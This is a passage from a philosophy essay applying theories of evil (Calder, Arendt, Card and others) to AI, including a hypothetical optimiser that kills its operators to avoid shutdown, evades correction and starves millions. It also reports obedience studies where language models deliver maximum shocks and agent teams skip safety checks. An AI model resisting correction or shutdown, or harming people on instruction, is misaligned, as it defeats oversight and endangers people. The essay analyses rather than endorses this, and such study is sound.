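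The second half of the first condition matters most for the optimiser. If the machine kills its operators so that they cannot switch it off, it wants them dead as a means, and it plainly qualifies, provided that a machine can desire things. If it covers all the farmland with factories, it doesn't want anyone to starve, but it does want a world without farms, in which people cannot eat. Calder's wording covers this case as long as "inconsistent" includes what is impossible in practice as well as what is contradictory. The man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance would then qualify too, but the cyclist who speeds along a shared path would not, because a fast ride is consistent with nobody getting hurt.

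The goal of making paperclips is unworthy on almost any view, since no number of paperclips makes up for the death of everyone. The judgment is less clear for a machine that kills humanity to make room for a far larger number of happy artificial minds. Moral philosophers who judge outcomes by adding up happiness might have to call that outcome better, which would make the machine's goal worthy and its act not evil. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt this way of judging outcomes, but it shows how much Calder's definition relies on a prior theory of which outcomes are better.

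Avoidable harm also raises a puzzle. Suppose a medical AI cures a common cancer by experimenting on unwilling patients, when a slower and harmless method would have worked. The cure together with the harm may still be better than neither. Calder could reply that the system wanted the harm for the sake of speed, since it could have had the cure anyway. Whether speed was worth the harm depends on how many other patients would have died waiting.

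Calder's account of evil character also requires the person to correctly believe that what he desires is significant harm to someone, or that he would believe this if he were not deceiving himself. This excludes a machine that genuinely does not know that people need farms. In later work, Calder also requires the evildoer to be close to the victim or the harm, whether socially, physically or through the evildoer's own agency, and treats more distant contributions as complicity. The optimiser builds the factories itself, so it is close enough. A chatbot that gave a poisoner one piece of advice might be only complicit.

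Matthew Kramer argues that evil actions come from sadism, heartlessness or recklessness. Sadism covers the torturer who is a problem for Garrard's view, and heartlessness covers people who feel nothing. The optimiser is not sadistic. It seems heartless, unless the word applies only to creatures that could have cared about others, and it would be reckless if it went ahead while knowing that it might endanger people.

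Formosa, in *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity*, objects that any list of evil motives will be incomplete, unhelpfully long or ad hoc. His own sample includes racism, envy, spite, boredom, greed, pride and a misguided sense of justice, and he says elsewhere that some evil acts come from anger or fear. Kramer might answer that a man who tortures somebody in anger has temporarily become heartless. But if anyone who can do such a thing counts as heartless, we no longer learn much about his motive by calling him that. Garrard and Morton avoid Formosa's objection because their accounts don't depend on which desire went unrestrained.

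Formosa leaves more to judgement. On his theory, an act is evil if it is wrong, if the agent is morally responsible for a very significant harm, and if the agent acted very badly given all the relevant factors, including how much the agent knew and planned, how reprehensible the motive was, and how great or gratuitous the harm was. No single factor is necessary. An optimiser that exterminated humanity would have planned carefully and done as much harm to people as possible, though none of it gratuitously. Its motive is harder to assess. Formosa suggests judging a motive by the attitude it implies towards the dignity of those affected, which is why he finds racism worse than anger. Treating people as raw material seems to imply the lowest possible opinion of their dignity, but only if the machine has any opinion of it at all.

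These philosophers do not use the six degrees of fault, so most of the entries below are inferences from their definitions and examples.

| Author | Lowest degree of fault that can be evil | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Malice | The evildoer delights in harm or hates the victim |
| Calder | Harm foreseen as a side effect | The agent may want only something that cannot come about without the harm |
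| Morton | Harm foreseen as a side effect | Knowingly selling a lethal product can be evil, but the organiser's negligence is not |
| Garrard | Recklessness | A person can know that he is endangering others and be wholly unmoved |
| Kramer | Recklessness | He lists it as one of the three motives |
| Formosa | Negligence | He allows that extreme negligence may be evil, though deliberate harm is likelier to be |

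All of them except Thomas can therefore call the optimiser's act evil, even if it lets people starve without aiming at their deaths, provided that these definitions apply to the machine.

### Whether a machine can silence a reason

The wording of the theories mostly suggests that a consideration can be silenced in an agent that never responded to it. Someone might object that an optimiser whose designers gave it no concern for people has silenced nothing. But McDowell's considerations "fail to operate as reasons", and they can fail from the start. Garrard writes of an "inability" to hear the victims' screams as significant, and an inability can be lifelong. A man who has never felt pity hardly seems less evil than one who trained himself out of it, although philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible for what he does if he is a psychopath.

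Still, not every missing restraint can count. A hurricane also kills without regard for human lives, but no one thinks it silences the reason to spare them. An agent can silence a reason only if it could have acted on it. The optimiser is a borderline case. It knows that people want to live, and it changes its plans in response to many kinds of facts, but it never counts their wish to live against a plan. Its designers might be able to correct this by changing one number, which suggests that it already has most of what it needs to act on that reason. A sceptic will reply that the corrected machine would only be counting lives as well as paperclips, which is not the same as recognising a moral reason to spare them. If the sceptic is right, the original machine did not silence a moral reason, because it could never have had one.

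The other doubt is about motives. An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome a score, and one that gives human life no weight leaves people out of the score. That omission is not itself a motive. Theories of missing restraint don't need it to be one, since they hold that the evildoer's fault is an absence, but something must still move the agent to act. Calder's condition is the hardest for a machine to meet, because he requires a desire. Morton's is easier, since his definition mentions only deliberation and the barriers that should have limited it, and a program that searches through possible plans and picks the highest-scoring one at least does something like deliberating.

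It also matters whether the machine itself uses the function. If it does so whenever it compares plans, much as Deep Blue scored chess positions, then the function explains what the machine does in roughly the way that a motive explains what a person does. In many AI systems, engineers use the function only during training, to adjust the system until its behaviour scores well. The finished system may never represent the function, just as people eat because they are hungry and not because eating helped their ancestors to reproduce. A function that left out human life might produce a system with no concern for people, or one that acquired some concern for them from its training data. To find out whether such a system lacks restraint, engineers would have to study how it makes choices.

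## Arendt on evil done without thinking

Theories of missing restraint explain evil by something missing from the evildoer's motives. Hannah Arendt, a Jewish political theorist who fled Germany in 1933 and later settled in New York, came to believe that what is missing could be thinking. Her phrase "the banality of evil" refers to her claim that ordinary people can do great evil through thoughtlessness, without monstrous motives. She had earlier described evil quite differently.

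### From radical evil to banality

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt called what happened in the concentration camps "radical evil". The term comes from Immanuel Kant, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with the first purely secular theory of evil. Kant meant a tendency in everybody to put self-love before the moral law. Arendt meant making human beings superfluous, which she thought greed, resentment and lust for power could not explain. The regime first stripped people of their legal rights. Then it corrupted their consciences, for instance by forcing a mother to choose which of her children would die. Finally, it destroyed their individuality, until they could only react. In a 1951 letter to the philosopher Karl Jaspers, Arendt distinguished making people superfluous from using them as means, which still leaves them human.

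The indifferent optimiser would treat people as almost literally superfluous, since it would only have uses for their land and metal. Arendt saw breaking people's spirit as central to the camps, but the optimiser would have no reason to do that first.

In 1961 Arendt went to Jerusalem to report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She saw a man who talked in clichés and worried about his career, not the monster she had expected. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she concluded that he had hardly any motives apart from personal advancement. The scholar Gershom Scholem complained that "the banality of evil" was a slogan and that her earlier analysis of radical evil had been more profound. Arendt replied that she had changed her mind and now thought evil was extreme but never radical, because it has no depth. She wrote that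 it can devastate the world because it spreads over the surface "like a fungus".

Peg Birmingham, in *Holes of Oblivion* (2003), argues that Arendt's two ideas fit together because the banality of evil is already at work in her earlier account of radical evil. On one reading, superfluousness concerns what the regime did to its victims, while banality concerns the perpetrators' state of mind. The Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) makes this distinction, locating banality in Eichmann's bureaucratic routine and radical evil in a regime that treated whole peoples as worthless. The letter to Scholem is consistent with this reading. Arendt gave up the suggestion that evil has demonic depths, but she never took back what she had written about superfluous people.

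### What thoughtlessness is

Arendt insisted that Eichmann wasn't stupid but lacked the ability "to think from the standpoint of somebody else". He complained at length to the Israeli policeman questioning him, a German Jew, that he had never got the promotion he thought he deserved in the SS, and seemed to expect sympathy. He also recalled visiting Berthold Storfer, a Jewish official he had worked with in Vienna, who was by then a prisoner in Auschwitz. Eichmann arranged lighter work for him, sweeping the gravel paths, and remembered the meeting as a normal, human encounter, though the SS shot Storfer six weeks later.

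Arendt developed the idea in the essay *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971), which separates thinking from knowing. A chemist can use knowledge brilliantly to work out how to make a poison gas without asking what the work means. Thinking, for Arendt, is a conversation with oneself. She took from Socrates the idea that people who have this conversation must live with the self they talk to, so a person who commits murder would have to live with a murderer, which few people would want. Thinking produces no moral rules and can undermine the ones a person has, but it frees that person to judge each case. Someone who only holds on to rules can exchange one set for another. Arendt thought many respectable Germans had done this when Hitler came to power, and again when he fell.

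Martin Heidegger, Arendt's teacher and one of the most celebrated philosophers of the twentieth century, joined the Nazi Party in 1933. His example doesn't refute Arendt, who asked only whether thinking might be among the things that make people hold back from evil. But it does show that even thinking at his level is not enough to ensure that they do.

### Guilt without intent to do wrong

In the epilogue to *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt questioned an assumption she found in all modern legal systems, that a crime requires an intent to do wrong. If Eichmann never grasped that he was doing wrong, he seemed to be innocent under that assumption. Yet she agreed that he should hang, and wrote the speech she thought his judges should have made. In it, she accepts for the sake of argument that only bad luck made him an instrument of mass murder. She argues that he still carried out the policy and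 so supported it, because in politics obedience and support are the same. Since the policy was to refuse to share the earth with the Jews and other peoples, she concludes that nobody could be expected to share the earth with him.

"Intent to do wrong" can mean intending an act that is wrong, or intending it while believing that it is wrong. Eichmann knew where the trains were going and meant them to get there. On the six degrees of fault, he at least foresaw the deaths with practical certainty, which is far worse than negligence. On Arendt's account, he lacked a sense that the killing was wrong, but criminal law does not usually require one. A man who kills his sister for the family's honour is guilty of murder even if he is sure that he did right. Arendt therefore overstated the conflict with the law. If her description of Eichmann is true, though, he is still a clear case of great evil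 without malice.

### The historians' Eichmann

Arendt's view that Eichmann did not think about what he was doing is probably false, at least in part. In 1957, while hiding in Argentina, Eichmann gave recorded interviews to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. He said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted in Europe, and he described himself as both a careful bureaucrat and a fanatical fighter for his people. David Cesarani, in *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), argued that Eichmann had become a committed antisemite who knew what he was doing, and pointed out that Arendt had attended only part of the trial. Bettina Stangneth, who studied the Argentine papers for *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), concluded that he had played the part of a dull official at his trial to save his life.

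Arendt knew some of this material, because *Life* magazine had published extracts from the interviews. She also knew that Eichmann had told his men near the end of the war that he would jump into his grave laughing because of the millions of deaths on his conscience. She dismissed such remarks as boasting. That is a reasonable explanation for a single remark, but it is much harder to believe for months of conversation among old comrades.

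Some of Arendt's defenders reply that a fanatic can be thoughtless too, if he no longer questions what his movement tells him. This is sensible, but it isn't quite what she said. In the 1971 essay, she denied that Eichmann's deeds could be traced to ideological conviction.

Arendt's general thesis could be true even if Eichmann was a poor example of it. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) offers a better one. It follows a battalion of middle-aged German reserve policemen whose commander, before their first massacre in Poland, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 stepped forward at once, and the battalion shot some 1,500 Jews that day. Browning attributes much of this to conformity and deference to authority. Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same records and blamed a murderous antisemitism common among Germans. It is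 hard to tell what the killers felt from records made long after a massacre, so people often turn to laboratory experiments.

### Milgram's volunteers

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, published his first obedience experiment in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the set-up. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from a range of backgrounds. Each man believed he was helping with a study of learning and played the teacher. He sat at a panel of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and had to give the learner, another man, a stronger shock after every wrong answer. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, with phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

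All 40 men in Milgram's experiment went to at least 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall, and 26 of them (65%) went to 450. Many sweated, trembled and protested. Milgram later explained the result by an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's will. He wrote that Arendt's thesis was closer to the truth than one might dare imagine.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), they argue that Milgram's volunteers went on because they believed in the cause of science at a great university. As a last resort, the experimenter said, "You have no other choice, you must go on", the only one of his standard phrases that is plainly an order. In a partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, everyone who heard that phrase refused to continue. If people were simply obedient,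 they should have complied. Milgram's volunteers also tended to say afterwards that they were glad to have helped.

A re-analysis by Kaposi and Sumeghy complicates both readings. It found that even in the sessions of men who went to the end, nearly half of the shock sequences broke the rules of the memory test, according to *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026). Some men read out the next question while the learner was protesting, so he could hardly have heard it. A man who was merely obedient would have followed the procedure, and a man devoted to science would have wanted the test to work.

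If Haslam and Reicher are right, the volunteers thought about what they were doing and reached a bad conclusion, which counts against thoughtlessness as the explanation. Malice doesn't explain it either, because hardly anyone in the room wished the learner harm. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that ordinary people will do serious harm without ill will than to Arendt's account of why they do it. It also doesn't settle what such people are like in general, and Luke Russell uses it to argue that being capable of evil under pressure does not make someone an evil person.

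### Machines that do not judge, and people who stop judging

In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that they saw "something like the banality of evil" in a reply from an early version of ChatGPT. Asked about the morality of transforming Mars to make it habitable, the chatbot had said that it had no moral beliefs because of the kind of machine it was. They compared this to the excuse of just following orders and blamed a moral indifference caused by unintelligence. Arendt, by contrast, thought highly intelligent people could be thoughtless, so she did not blame thoughtlessness on a lack of intelligence. Models have become far more capable since 2023, but on her view this alone would not make them think.

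Yacobi (2025), in *Moral Limits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to Arendt. He writes that AI systems do not hate anyone or intend harm, but they also do not care and have no conscience guiding them. He concludes that they cannot be moral agents and that their designers are fully accountable for the results.

Arendt described thoughtlessness as a danger for everybody, scholars included, because everybody is able to stop and think. If an AI system lacks that ability, calling its harms banal evil is a metaphor, like calling a stone blind because it can't see. A lifelong lack of pity might count as a missing restraint, but a lifelong inability to think doesn't fit Arendt's account, because she faulted Eichmann for not using an ability that he shared with everyone else.

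The other application avoids this problem because the ones who stop thinking are human. The Carnegie Council warns that AI encourages people to be subservient to a machine and lets organisations deny responsibility, much as businesses hire consultants to justify what they already wanted to do. It borrows the term "moral outsourcing" from Rumman Chowdhury, who observed that nobody talks about "my racist toaster", yet people do describe algorithms this way, which shifts blame from the makers to the product. Yacobi gives the example of predictive policing, where officers may follow a biased score because it looks like neutral arithmetic.

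The Carnegie Council goes further and sees the aim of making human work redundant as the beginning of radical evil. This stretches Arendt's idea too far. A translator who loses her job to a machine keeps her rights, her conscience and her individuality, which the camps set out to destroy.

The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to a machine. Over 80% cheated when they only had to set the machine a goal, but cheating was less common when they had to give it explicit rules. Someone who writes a rule for cheating has to think about what he is asking for. The people who told the machine to favour profit wanted the money, so they were not free of bad motives, but they could leave the details to the machine and did not have to think about how they would get the money.

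### Obedience experiments on language models

The same studies found that language models followed fully unethical instructions more often than people did, though the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Other researchers have since put newer models in the role of Milgram's volunteers.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested 11 openly available models on a panel of 12 buttons, with scripted messages for the experimenter and the learner. They ran each model 30 times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 2,640 runs. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 runs, or about 20%, and three of the smaller models accounted for 63 of the 65. Kimi-K2.5 did not press it in any condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy say that most models "reached or approached" the final shock, but this describes the models' worst runs better than their typical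 ones.

In another condition, the software deleted each model's comments from the record it saw on later turns, leaving only the words for pressing and refusing. The total rose from 65 to 105, and for DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 0 to 18 of 30 runs. Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran no significance tests, but the effect on that model is large. Seeing a record of only button presses may have made the models more likely to press again. This is a simpler explanation than comparing the deleted comments to Arendt's inner conversation, although a model that could no longer read its own objections was less likely to act on them. The software could also override a refusal without anyone deciding that it should. Some models tended to ignore the required format when they refused, so the program discarded the answer and asked again, and sometimes the model then pressed.

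The rate was much higher in a second experiment, which Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes in a Calcalist interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team gave the teacher's role to agents built on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The agents went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs, and afterwards they rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. However, if a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. A model that accepts this instruction may be playing a part in a story, and what it does in a story is weak evidence of what it would do to a real person.

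The models' training data presumably also includes accounts of Milgram's experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows why this matters, using another classic experiment. In it, a group gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line to see whether the subject will go along. One model, gpt-oss-120B, never went along when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, often stating the right answer before overriding it. A model that recognises Milgram's set-up might likewise reproduce his result because it is famous. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. This finding is less exposed to the same worry because it does not depend on a textbook experiment.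 Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist quoted in the article, thinks that models copy this pattern from human conversations.

Arendt's Eichmann could not see what he had done from anyone else's point of view. The Haifa agents' failure was different, if their ratings are meaningful, because they could apparently say which shocks were worse and gave them anyway. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu found a similar gap between words and actions in four leading models, according to Harvard's Ash Center. The models reported feeling conflicted about hard moral dilemmas and then made sweeping choices. One could call this thoughtless because the moral talk has no effect on the act. But the talk and the act may come from separate habits learned in training, in which case no thinking took place that could have stopped the act.

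### Responsibility in teams of agents

A better test would compare the same model across settings, to see whether it stops checking for harm in some but not others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In this exercise, any patient whose sepsis the program missed would die. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how many patients to miss. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and each coder wrote one part of the program.

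The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability did not always widen the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

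To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Sometimes nobody ran the whole program, which resembles negligence. At other times an agent saw the harm and did nothing, or said it was somebody else's job, which is closer to Eichmann's defence that he dealt only with transport. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant. Because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, even the 84% figure does not prove that they caused the gap.

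The sepsis results bear on whether a machine can fail to think. The same model checked for harm more often when it worked alone than in a team, so it was able to check, and something about dividing the work made it use that ability less often. This failure is closer to what Arendt meant than that of a machine that could never have checked. But checking a program for missed patients is very different from a conversation with oneself about whether one could live with having missed them.

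The most reliable way to close the gap was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Group chats, mutual review, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it.

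## Card's view that evil is foreseeable, intolerable and inexcusable harm

Claudia Card, who taught philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started from what the victims of evil suffer, whereas Arendt and the philosophers who blame malice or a missing restraint look for its source in the people who do it. On Card's theory, a catastrophe that nobody wanted can still be an evil.

Card called her theory the atrocity paradigm because she took atrocities as her model cases. According to a review of *The Atrocity Paradigm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she chose them because nobody seriously disputes that they are evil, because philosophers had neglected them, and because they show the main features of evil on a large scale. Her list includes the Holocaust, the My Lai massacre, the threat to life from pollution and global warming, and the Tuskegee experiments, in which US government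 doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated to study it. Hardly anyone pollutes out of hatred for the victims, so a theory that covers all these cases is unlikely to require malice.

### From culpable wrongdoing to inexcusable wrongs

Card's *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002) defines an evil as a reasonably foreseeable harm that somebody culpably inflicts, tolerates, aggravates or maintains. The harm must also deprive other people, or seriously risk depriving them, of the basics that make a life "possible and tolerable or decent", or that make a death decent. In *Confronting Evils* (2010), Card revised the definition of evils to "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

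The main change is from "culpable" to "inexcusable". A rule can be inexcusable, but only someone who can be at fault can be culpable. Card explained the change to Brooks (2010), in *Booksmart*, by pointing to institutions in which many people each play a part. Even if none of them is fully at fault, the institution's rules may have no excuse, and the collective harm each person contributes to "completely outruns that individual's contribution". For example, a prison might keep people in total isolation for years because its guards follow a rule that an official wrote long ago in the honest belief that solitude reforms criminals. Nobody since has had both the job of reviewing the rule and the power to change it. There may be no culpable person in this case, so the prisoners' suffering might not be an evil on the 2002 definition, though it would be on the 2010 definition if nothing excuses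 the rule.

In a review of *Confronting Evils*, Perring (2012) notes that Card does not call people evil and denies that everyone who takes part in an evil institution is culpable. Card also holds that people are culpable if they have no excuse, but that how much blame they deserve depends on their reasons, aims and circumstances.

### What makes a harm intolerable

An intolerable harm is one that makes a life not worth living from the standpoint of the being living it. Card meant this as a standard for what anyone should have to bear, so an enslaved man who finds reasons to go on living has still suffered an intolerable harm. In an interview for UW–Madison's *From bad to worse* (2001), she included clean air, water, food, sleep, shelter and ties to other people among the basics. Cheating is usually an ordinary wrong because it takes none of these away.

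Relationships are on the list because people can lose what makes life worth living without losing their lives. In *Genocide and Social Death*, Card (2003) argues that genocide differs from other mass murder because it destroys the social ties that give people an identity and their lives a meaning. In *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?*, Beit-Arie (2024) extends the idea to islanders whose land disappears under the sea, who may survive but lose their homes and communities for good. The extension is debatable, since some refugees build good lives elsewhere. On this view, an AI system could do intolerable harm without killing anyone. Losing a job to AI would not usually count as intolerable harm, but it might for someone who then lost her home and could not feed her children.

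### Who has to foresee the harm

Card's definition requires that the harm be reasonably foreseeable but does not specify by whom. The natural reading, as in the law of negligence, is that a reasonable person in the wrongdoer's position could have foreseen it, even if the wrongdoer did not. Card told a UW–Madison interviewer that the wrongdoing behind an evil can be "negligent, reckless, unscrupulous or callous from indifference", so negligence is the lowest degree of fault that can be evil on her theory.

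Morton thought that a hungover organiser whose negligence let people starve did wrong but not evil. On Card's definition, the starvation is an evil, because anyone in that job could have foreseen it and a night's drinking doesn't excuse the negligence.

The foreseeability condition rules out some serious wrongs. Perring lists fully culpable wrongdoing that is not foreseeably harmful among the positions that Card places between good and evil. For example, a thief might steal a van carrying medicine that a remote clinic is waiting for, when nothing about the van suggests what is inside. The theft is wrong and people may die because of it, but on Card's view it is not an evil.

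### What counts as an excuse

Lawyers usually distinguish an excuse, which reduces the blame for a wrong, from a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong. Card's condition seems to cover both. In a passage that Beit-Arie quotes, Card says that a deed is inexcusable if no "morally appropriate and defensible reason" supports it. People who do evil usually have reasons, but these "carry no moral weight". Ordinary human weakness doesn't count as an excuse either.

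Beit-Arie applies this to climate change. Burning fossil fuels gives people same-day delivery and more flights to choose from. Beit-Arie accepts that comfort is normally worth promoting, but argues that it carries no weight against other people's deaths and the loss of their homes. This argument covers only luxuries that people could easily avoid, so a hospital's emissions would presumably be excusable.

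The reviewer of *Confronting Evils* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the condition leaves any room for excuses, since it is hard to see what could excuse causing a harm so bad that nobody should have to suffer it. Card's example is an army that enslaves its prisoners of war because the alternative is to kill them. She says that people who choose slavery here may be excusably tolerating an evil. The reviewer replies that if they have a good excuse, the slavery isn't an evil by her definition, and if it is still an evil, intolerable harm seems to be enough to make it one.

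Card's revision suggests that enslaving prisoners can be an evil even when the officer responsible has an excuse. An officer who can only have prisoners enslaved instead of killed has an excuse for doing so. But the practice of killing or enslaving prisoners can still be inexcusable, because the army could just hold them, and the slavery is then an evil because it is part of that practice.

The same reviewer uses the Bengal famine of 1943. One book blames Winston Churchill's contempt for Indians, while a critic of the book blames a combination of wartime disasters. The reviewer suggests that we may need to know why the famine happened before we can say whether it was something no one should have to suffer. This is less convincing, because starvation is intolerable for the person starving, whatever caused it, and the historians' disagreement is about whether anyone had an excuse.

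### Why Card leaves out motive

Card left motive out of her definition because she wanted a theory that would help relieve victims' suffering, and she thought that studying perpetrators' motives distracts from this. She also wanted to set priorities. In her view, for example, stopping domestic violence is more important than winning equal pay for women.

Card's definition of evil requires both a terrible harm and an inexcusable wrong, so suffering is not all that matters. She objected that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness and suffering they cause, give no independent value to agents and their choices. An earthquake and a massacre may cause the same suffering, but only the massacre wrongs anyone. She also opposed the Stoics, who held that good character is the most important thing in life, or even the only good thing, and that whatever lies beyond our control matters little.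 She argued that this view gives suffering too little weight and overlooks harms that damage the will itself, as torture can. She grouped Kant with the Stoics because in his theory the victims' suffering is incidental to what makes a deed evil.

Motive does matter to what she calls diabolical evil. In the earlier book, this means knowingly trying to corrupt other people morally, as the Nazis did when they gave some camp prisoners power over others. In the later book, it means doing one evil for the sake of another. But she treats diabolical evil as only a special kind of evil.

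Calder, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on evil, argues that Card's theory implicitly restricts evildoers' motives. He reasons that if evildoers must foresee the harm and have no justification for it, they must want something that does not justify that harm. He thinks this restriction accounts for part of the theory's plausibility.

The first half of Calder's objection goes too far, since a negligent person does not foresee the harm. The second half depends on what counts as having an excuse. Suppose two companies release the same barely tested vaccine during an epidemic, and it kills some of the people who take it. One company wants to end the epidemic and the other only wants to beat its competitors. If an excuse only requires that there be a good reason for the release, both companies have one, whatever their motives. If the company must also have acted for that reason, only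 the first has an excuse, and the theory depends on motive after all. Most people would probably want to deny the second company an excuse, so Calder seems right about such cases. But this motive requirement is very easy to meet, because any aim that fails to justify the harm is enough, including making paperclips.

### Whether evil is just extreme wrongdoing

Luke Russell argues that an evil act is simply a very wrong act. Card's theory looks especially open to the charge that it treats evil as merely very wrong, because her definition seems to amount to a wrong plus a great deal of harm. She can't reply, as Steiner does, that evildoers take pleasure in doing wrong, or, as Calder does, that evil requires intending significant harm while wrongdoing doesn't.

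Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington give a different reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains by comparing altruism with heroism. Altruistic and heroic acts are both done for other people and involve some sacrifice or risk for the agent. But an act is more altruistic the more the agent does it for others, and more heroic the more the agent sacrifices or risks. The two concepts are therefore distinct even though they share the same elements. Liberto and Harrington suggest that on Card's theory, the amount of harm similarly determines how evil something is, but not how wrong it is. If two pharmacists make the same careless mistake, and one kills a single patient while the other kills fifty, their mistakes might be equally wrong although the second is the greater evil.

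Calder rejects this account. One difficulty is that harm often seems to affect how wrong an act is, since knowingly poisoning a city's water is worse than knowingly poisoning one family's. Liberto and Harrington could make the weaker claim that harm matters more to evil than to wrongness. That is plausible, but it makes the distinction between evil and wrongness much less sharp than the one between altruism and heroism.

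### Evil institutions and the case of marriage

For Card, a social practice is an evil institution if its normal or correct operation foreseeably leads to intolerable harm, without justification or excuse. Genocide is the clearest example. Card also put capital punishment, marriage and motherhood in this category.

Card argues that the rules of marriage trap victims of abuse. Marriage gives partners incentives to stay in a broken relationship and makes it hard to leave. It also gives an abuser almost unlimited access to the victim and makes some kinds of abuse difficult to detect or prove. She concludes that the abuse is inexcusable, because it is a foreseeable result of the institution working as it should, and people could replace marriage with something less dangerous. One replacement she liked was a fixed-term contract that the couple could renew if both agreed.

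The reviewer of the earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that marriage can make abuse harder to find and stop, but does not think Card has shown that the alternatives are better. Many people regard marriage as mainly a religious institution and would see an attempt to impose a secular replacement as an attack on their freedom. Card also did not examine the evidence on shared child-rearing, such as studies of Israeli kibbutzim. If the alternatives are worse or unworkable, the harm that marriage makes possible may be excusable.

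Calder raises a more basic objection, that an institution is evil only if intolerable harm is essential to it. Genocide cannot occur without suffering and the loss of social vitality, but many marriages are free of abuse, so he counts genocide as an evil institution but not marriage.

This gives the more believable answer about marriage, but it is too lenient elsewhere. An industry that sent miners into unventilated tunnels because fans are expensive, and lost hundreds of them every year, would seem a good candidate for evil. Yet the deaths would not be essential to mining, or even to mining without fans, since in a lucky year everyone might survive. Card's test can condemn this practice without condemning every dangerous one. Road traffic also kills people foreseeably, but roads carry food and ambulances, which excuses the harm in a way that saving money on fans does not.

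### One catastrophe and two possible wrongdoers

Suppose a company builds the indifferent optimiser to run its factories. Before release, the company's own testers report that the machine gives no weight to human safety when it plans and works around attempts to correct it. The directors release it anyway because a competitor is close behind. The machine takes over farmland and water supplies for new factories, and millions of people starve.

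If the machine is the wrongdoer, the case easily meets much of Card's definition. Starvation is an intolerable harm, and a machine capable of taking over a country's farmland could surely have foreseen it. The machine need not have aimed at anyone's death, and making more paperclips does not excuse the deaths. But it is unclear whether the machine did wrong at all. Card does not count earthquakes and floods as evils when no moral agent caused them or could have prevented them. If the machine is no more a moral agent than a flood is, its role in the deaths does not make them an evil.

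If the developers are the wrongdoers instead, the harm is the same. It was foreseeable, because the testers had warned the directors that the machine would disregard people's safety. The directors did not need to know that farmland would be lost first. Even without the warning, they would have found it hard to claim surprise, since Bostrom had described this sort of machine in 2003. Wanting to beat a competitor carries no moral weight against millions of lives, so the harm was also inexcusable, and the starvation is therefore an evil.

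This second argument does not depend on what the machine wanted, knew or felt, or on whether the directors wished anyone harm. It would apply equally to a dam that the company knew was cracked. On Card's theory, then, an AI catastrophe can be an evil even if nobody involved was malicious or intended the harm, provided that somebody's wrongdoing or an indefensible practice produced it.

The directors might offer a better excuse than competition, such as that the machine would have gone on to cure diseases. Curing diseases, unlike same-day delivery, carries moral weight. But it excuses the release only if the cures could not have been achieved without the danger. If another six months of work would have made the machine safe, the directors would have to show that the lives lost by waiting outweighed the risk.

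They might also say that their competitor was about to release something even worse. If that was true, and releasing their own machine really prevented it, they would resemble the officer who chooses slavery for the prisoners over death. But every company in a race can say the same about the others, so each might have some excuse even if there is none for the race as a whole. Card's revision allows for this. In a passage that Beit-Arie quotes, she writes that people can suffer intolerable harm from an indefensible practice "even though no one is culpable". Beit-Arie relies on the same point about climate change, where so many people contribute that it is hard to say who is most to blame.

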